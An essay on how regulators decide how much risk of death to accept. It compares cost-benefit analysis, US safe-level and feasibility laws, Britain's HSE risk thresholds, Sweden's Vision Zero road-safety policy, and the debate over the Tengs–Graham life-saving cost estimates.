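When EPA tightened its limit on fine particles in 2024, it published an estimate of the costs but could not use it to choose the limit. The Clean Air Act requires the agency to set air quality standards that protect health. The trucking industry and three states challenged EPA's 1997 limits on ozone and fine particles because the agency had ignored the cost of meeting them. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the Act "unambiguously bars" EPA from considering costs when it sets these standards, as the Environmental Law Institute (2001) reported. A writer in the magazine *Resources* wondered how disproportionate a burden Americans would accept to keep treating clean air as priceless.

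Hardly any useful activity is perfectly safe, so regulators need a reason to stop tightening a rule at some point. Under cost-benefit analysis, they stop when the next step would cost more than it is worth, but regulators who can't put a price on risk need some other reason.

### Safe levels and feasible levels

Keating describes two kinds of US law that usually require greater reductions in risk than cost-benefit analysis would. One kind, safe-level laws, mostly covers air, food and water, and requires officials to reduce a risk until it is no longer significant, whatever the cost. For example, the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 allows pesticide residue on food only if there is "reasonable certainty that no harm will result", with an extra margin of safety for infants and children.

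Feasibility laws are more common in workplace safety. They require an industry to keep reducing a significant risk until no workable technology is left or further reductions would threaten the industry's long-term survival. Part of the Clean Air Act works the same way for hazardous pollutants such as benzene, where EPA must require the greatest reduction it considers achievable, taking cost into account.

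Under both kinds of law, officials have to decide which risks are significant. In a 1980 Supreme Court case about benzene in workplaces, Justice John Paul Stevens suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly insignificant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from breathing petrol vapour significant. The second risk is a million times the first, so officials have a lot of room for judgement.

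A law that requires a safe level of pollution is hard to apply to fine particles, because they seem to have no safe threshold. That would mean any limit above zero leaves some deaths. The law doesn't demand zero, since the court read it as requiring standards no stricter than necessary to protect health. EPA therefore has to decide how much risk to allow without considering cost. The legal scholars Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz argued in 2014 that the agency's air standards had often been looser than cost-benefit analysis would recommend.

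### Britain's bands of risk

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace dangers, uses numerical thresholds to decide which risks call for judgement. It normally treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers. For members of the public exposed to a danger that somebody else creates, the limit is 1 in 10,000, or 100 micromorts a year. HSE regards a risk below one micromort a year as broadly acceptable and doesn't usually ask for further precautions.

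Between those levels, an employer must reduce the risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This test comes from a 1949 court case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. HSE has never set a ratio for "grossly". The British system does involve a price, because HSE uses a money value for preventing a death when it compares costs with benefits. But an employer may have to pay for a safeguard that would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test.

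At the average US death rate per mile, driving 200 miles a week carries about 114 micromorts a year, slightly more than HSE would normally let a factory impose on its neighbours.

An invented example shows how far apart the different rules can be. Some chemical plants expose 100,000 neighbours to a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000, so ten people die each year on average. Filters would cost $20 million a year and prevent five of the deaths. Sealed tanks would cost another $40 million and prevent two more, and new furnaces another $100 million and prevent one more. A completely different process would bring the risk down to one micromort each, but it would cost more than the industry earns. The table uses a VSL of $10 million and takes "grossly disproportionate" to mean more than three times the benefit:

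| Rule | What the plants must install | Deaths left each year |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | Filters | 5 |
| British test | Filters and sealed tanks | 3 |
| Feasibility | Filters, sealed tanks and new furnaces | 2 |
| Safe level, set at one micromort | The new process, or they must close | 0.1 or fewer |

Each rule allows some deaths unless the plants close. The feasibility rule also makes the neighbours' protection depend on the industry's profits. If the plants earned less, they might not have to buy the furnaces, even though the fumes would be just as dangerous.

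### Sweden's Vision Zero

Sweden's parliament adopted a more ambitious principle, Vision Zero, in October 1997. *The Vision Zero and its Consequences* (Belin, Johansson and colleagues, 1997) contains part of the government memorandum behind it. The goal is that eventually nobody will die or be seriously injured on the roads, because such harm "can never be ethically acceptable". It does not cover minor injuries or damaged cars.

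The memorandum compares road deaths in Sweden in the early 1990s with deaths on railways and airlines. Car drivers died at a rate of 5.8 per billion kilometres, compared with 0.07 for train passengers, and commercial airlines had no deaths. Railways and airlines were designed to cope with human error, while road safety depended on everybody making the right decision. Swedish law put nearly all the responsibility on road users. Under Vision Zero, the people who design roads and vehicles have the final responsibility for safety. Drivers must still obey the rules, but if they don't, the designers have to find another way to prevent deaths.

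Engineers now start from the force that a human body can survive. This suggests speed limits of about 30 km/h where cars mix with pedestrians, 50 km/h where cars can hit each other side-on, and 70 km/h where they can collide head-on. Sweden has put cable barriers between opposing lanes on many rural roads, which makes higher speeds less dangerous. It has also replaced traffic lights with roundabouts, which tend to have more crashes but fewer deaths because cars move more slowly.

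Some of the changes are inside vehicles. A 2006 study of 3,000 Swedish drivers by Maria Krafft and colleagues found that 82% wore a seat belt in cars without a reminder and 99% in cars with one. By 2017, 97% of Swedish public transport buses had a device that stops a drunk driver from starting the engine.

About 540 people a year were dying on Swedish roads when the policy began. In 2025 the number was 203, the lowest since the Second World War, according to the government agency Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026). That is 1.9 deaths per 100,000 people, less than a fifth of the US rate, though Americans also drive more. These figures slightly exaggerate the fall since 1997, because Sweden has systematically excluded suicides from the count since 2010. There were 21 suicides on the roads in 2024.

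It is hard to say how much of the fall Vision Zero caused. Deaths had already dropped from 904 in 1989 to about 525 in 1996, a faster yearly decline than Sweden has managed since. Belin and colleagues attributed that earlier drop mainly to a pause in traffic growth, and noted that fewer young people were driving. The later decline lasted much longer and continued through periods of economic growth, so safer roads and cars probably explain much of it.

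Sweden has had mixed success with its interim targets. It aimed to halve road deaths to 270 by 2007 and missed (Sørensen, Elvik and colleagues, *A new Objective for Road Safety in Sweden*, 2007). The next target was at most 220 deaths in 2020, and Sweden met it with 204, in the first year of the pandemic. But deaths have stayed between 203 and 229 a year since 2019. The target for 2030 is at most 133 (Trafikverket, the Swedish Transport Administration, *Kort sammanfattning av Analysrapporten 2024*, 2025). To reach it, Sweden would have to cut deaths by more than a third in five years.

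### Whether Vision Zero still accepts deaths

Tingvall and Haworth (1999) state in *Vision Zero* that safety cannot be traded for mobility, but Sweden still makes that trade. In 2025 the most common speed limits on the roads where people died were 70 and 80 km/h. Lower limits would probably save some lives straight away, but journeys would take longer. The 1997 memorandum even estimates that Swedes would pay almost 12 million kronor to prevent one statistical death, and it recommends a total value of 12.9 million for judging road investments.

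Supporters of Vision Zero reply that they treat such compromises as temporary. Police forces don't aim for an economically ideal number of murders, although no country spends everything it has on preventing them. An official who thinks 203 deaths is 203 too many will keep looking for a cheaper barrier or a better car, whereas one who thinks it is the right number, given the costs, has no reason to. But until those improvements arrive, the government has still decided that preventing the remaining deaths would cost too much.

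The memorandum also reports that very few Swedes accepted that people should die on the roads, yet many opposed general safety measures such as lower speed limits. Many blamed crashes on careless individuals. Someone who thinks this way may oppose a lower limit without accepting the deaths, because she doesn't believe that careful drivers cause them. This is another reason to doubt that opposition to a safety rule shows that people knowingly accept the risk.

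### Is an unreachable goal irrational?

*Vision Zero* (Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson 2007) reports that critics of the policy most often call its goal irrational. An earlier paper, *Rational policy goals* (Rosencrantz 2006), tests the goal against criteria that Edvardsson and Hansson had developed. A goal is rational if it guides action, so it should be precise and motivating, and people should be able to get closer to it and measure their progress, even if they can't reach it. Justice, for example, is a sensible goal even though few people expect a perfectly just society.

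Vision Zero does well on closeness, since there are always ways to prevent more deaths. It does less well on precision because it has no deadline. If Sweden misses an interim target, it can set an easier one. The goal also gives no way to compare deaths with serious injuries, and serious injuries had stayed at about the same level while deaths fell. Rosencrantz concludes that Vision Zero passes all four tests at least minimally, but leaves open whether such a distant goal might discourage people.

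This answers the complaint that zero is impossible, but not the argument by the Norwegian road safety researcher Rune Elvik that trying to reach zero could kill people. In *Can injury prevention efforts go too far?* (1999), Elvik points out that if minimising deaths were an absolute principle, governments would have to choose healthy people by lot and use their organs to save several patients each. Vision Zero's supporters can easily reject that, because a duty to build safe roads doesn't imply a duty to reduce deaths by any means.

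Elvik's economic argument is more serious. Richer people tend to live longer, so a very expensive safety programme might cause deaths elsewhere by making a country poorer. He designed a hypothetical programme that would cut Norway's road deaths from about 300 a year to 90. Estimates of how much lost income leads to one extra death ranged from 25 million to 317 million Norwegian kroner. Using the lowest estimate, he calculated that the programme would cause 1,355 deaths a year while preventing 210.

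That result depends heavily on which estimate he uses of the income loss that causes one death. His figures imply a loss of about 34 billion kroner a year. If every 317 million lost causes one death, the programme would cause about 107 deaths and still prevent 210. Elvik concedes that no study fully proves that lower income causes the deaths, though he thinks it probably does. Money spent on crash barriers is also income for the people who make them, so the cost of a programme isn't the same as the country's loss of income. He claims only that a net increase in deaths can't be ruled out, which seems right.

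Another of his findings may matter more in practice. In a separate report, Elvik (1999) estimated that Norway could prevent about 180 road deaths a year without spending more, by choosing measures whose benefits exceeded their costs. That is most of the deaths that the hypothetical Vision Zero programme would prevent. Norway's main problem, at least in 1999, was that it spent its safety money on the wrong measures.

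### The argument from scarce resources

Elvik's second finding illustrates the same problem, on a larger scale, as Ashenfelter's example of the city that could afford to fix only two of its three streets. Money spent on an expensive safeguard can't also pay for a cheaper one that would save more lives. This is a reason to leave some deaths unprevented, whatever people think about their own risks.

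The best-known evidence comes from *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs and colleagues, 1995), which collected published estimates for 587 American measures, from vaccinations to pollution controls, and calculated the cost of each year of life saved. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

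Tengs and John Graham, who supervised the research at Harvard, then studied the 185 measures that had national data. Tengs explained the results in a 1997 report for the NCPA, a think tank. The United States was spending $21.4 billion a year on these measures and saving 592,000 years of life. It could have saved about 1.23 million years of life by spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures. The additional years are equivalent to roughly 60,000 lives a year.

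In one of her examples, controlling radioactive emissions from plants that refine phosphorus cost $5.4 million per year of life saved, while screening black newborns for sickle cell anaemia cost $236. Moving $45,000 a year from the plants to screening would save another 192 years of life among the children. On the same figures, the people near the plants would lose about three days of life in total.

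Graham called the existing pattern of spending "statistical murder". In the *Whitman* case, he joined a group of economists who asked the Supreme Court to allow cost-benefit analysis. Their brief cited his work with Tengs to support the claim that better spending could save tens of thousands more lives. In 2001 he became head of the White House office that reviews federal regulations.

### Heinzerling's criticism

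Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, found that much of the spending counted in these calculations never took place. That money was therefore not available to save lives in other ways. Of the 185 measures, 90 were environmental, and EPA had put only 11 of those into effect. The most expensive item in the 1995 survey, at $99 billion per year of life saved, was a control on chloroform from paper mills that nobody had proposed. Another 31 were asbestos bans that EPA had never imposed or that a court had overturned.

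Tengs replied that, according to the experts she interviewed, firms might have adopted some of the measures anyway. She said the study had treated only 20 of the 185 measures as completely unused. By Heinzerling's count, the study therefore treated at least 59 environmental measures as partly or fully in place even though EPA had never required them. Few firms seem likely to adopt such expensive controls voluntarily.

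The list also contained duplicates. Controls on arsenic from glass plants appeared twice in the 1995 survey, at $2.3 million and $51 million per year of life saved, because two analysts had produced different estimates. The phosphorus plants appeared five times in the later study. If the calculation counted a switch from one analyst's estimate to another's as a saving, it exaggerated the possible gains.

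Other problems made pollution controls look worse than they were. The studies counted only years of life, leaving out nonfatal illness and damage to nature. For toxic substances, researchers could often measure only cancer deaths. The studies also discounted future years of life by 5% a year, so a year of life 42 years away counted for about an eighth of a year now. This reduces the measured benefit of rules against slow diseases such as cancer. Tengs argued that without discounting, a government would always do better to invest its money and save more lives later. Heinzerling answered that a regulator who waits 40 years can't then prevent today's exposure.

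Her most damaging criticism is of how people used the number. Over half of the possible gain came from medicine, such as doctors advising patients to stop smoking. Only about 5% came from controlling toxins, and less than 2%, or at most about 1,200 of the 60,000 lives, came from moving money within EPA's own programmes. Yet Graham cited the total in Congress as evidence that the regulatory system needed reform. Tengs herself objected to using the studies to judge EPA.

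### What survives

The estimate of 60,000 lives is too unreliable to use even as a measure of misspent money, and it is not a count of people killed by regulation. The large differences in cost are harder to dismiss. Discounting at 5% reduces the value of preventing a death 30 years away by a factor of about four, too little to explain why the median toxin control cost 58 times as much per year of life saved as the median injury measure. Counting the illness and damage to nature that toxin controls prevent would narrow the gap further, though probably not for the most extreme cases. Similar gaps exist today. GiveWell, which recommends charities, estimates that distributing malaria nets prevents the death of a young child for about $7,000. A $12 million road-safety rule that prevents one death costs as much as preventing about 1,700 deaths with nets.

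The argument from scarce resources is strongest when one organisation can move money from one use to another, as a road agency can between junctions. Claes Tingvall, who helped design Vision Zero, accepted this in 1997, when he wrote that society must always take an opportunity to save lives unless a more cost-effective measure would bring the same benefit.

The argument that the money could save more lives elsewhere is much weaker when the regulator doesn't control the money. If EPA drops a rule on phosphorus plants, the savings go to the plants' owners and customers, and no hospital gets a larger budget for screening newborns. People near the plants lose some protection without anyone else becoming safer. An official who uses the argument to reject a rule should be able to name the cheaper safeguard and show that someone will pay for it.

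The argument also does not settle how large the safety budget should be. In her report for the NCPA, Tengs suggests spending no more than a few hundred thousand dollars per year of life. She bases that figure on economists' estimates that people trade money for survival at $3 million to $7 million per life, so this part of her argument does depend on everyday trade-offs.
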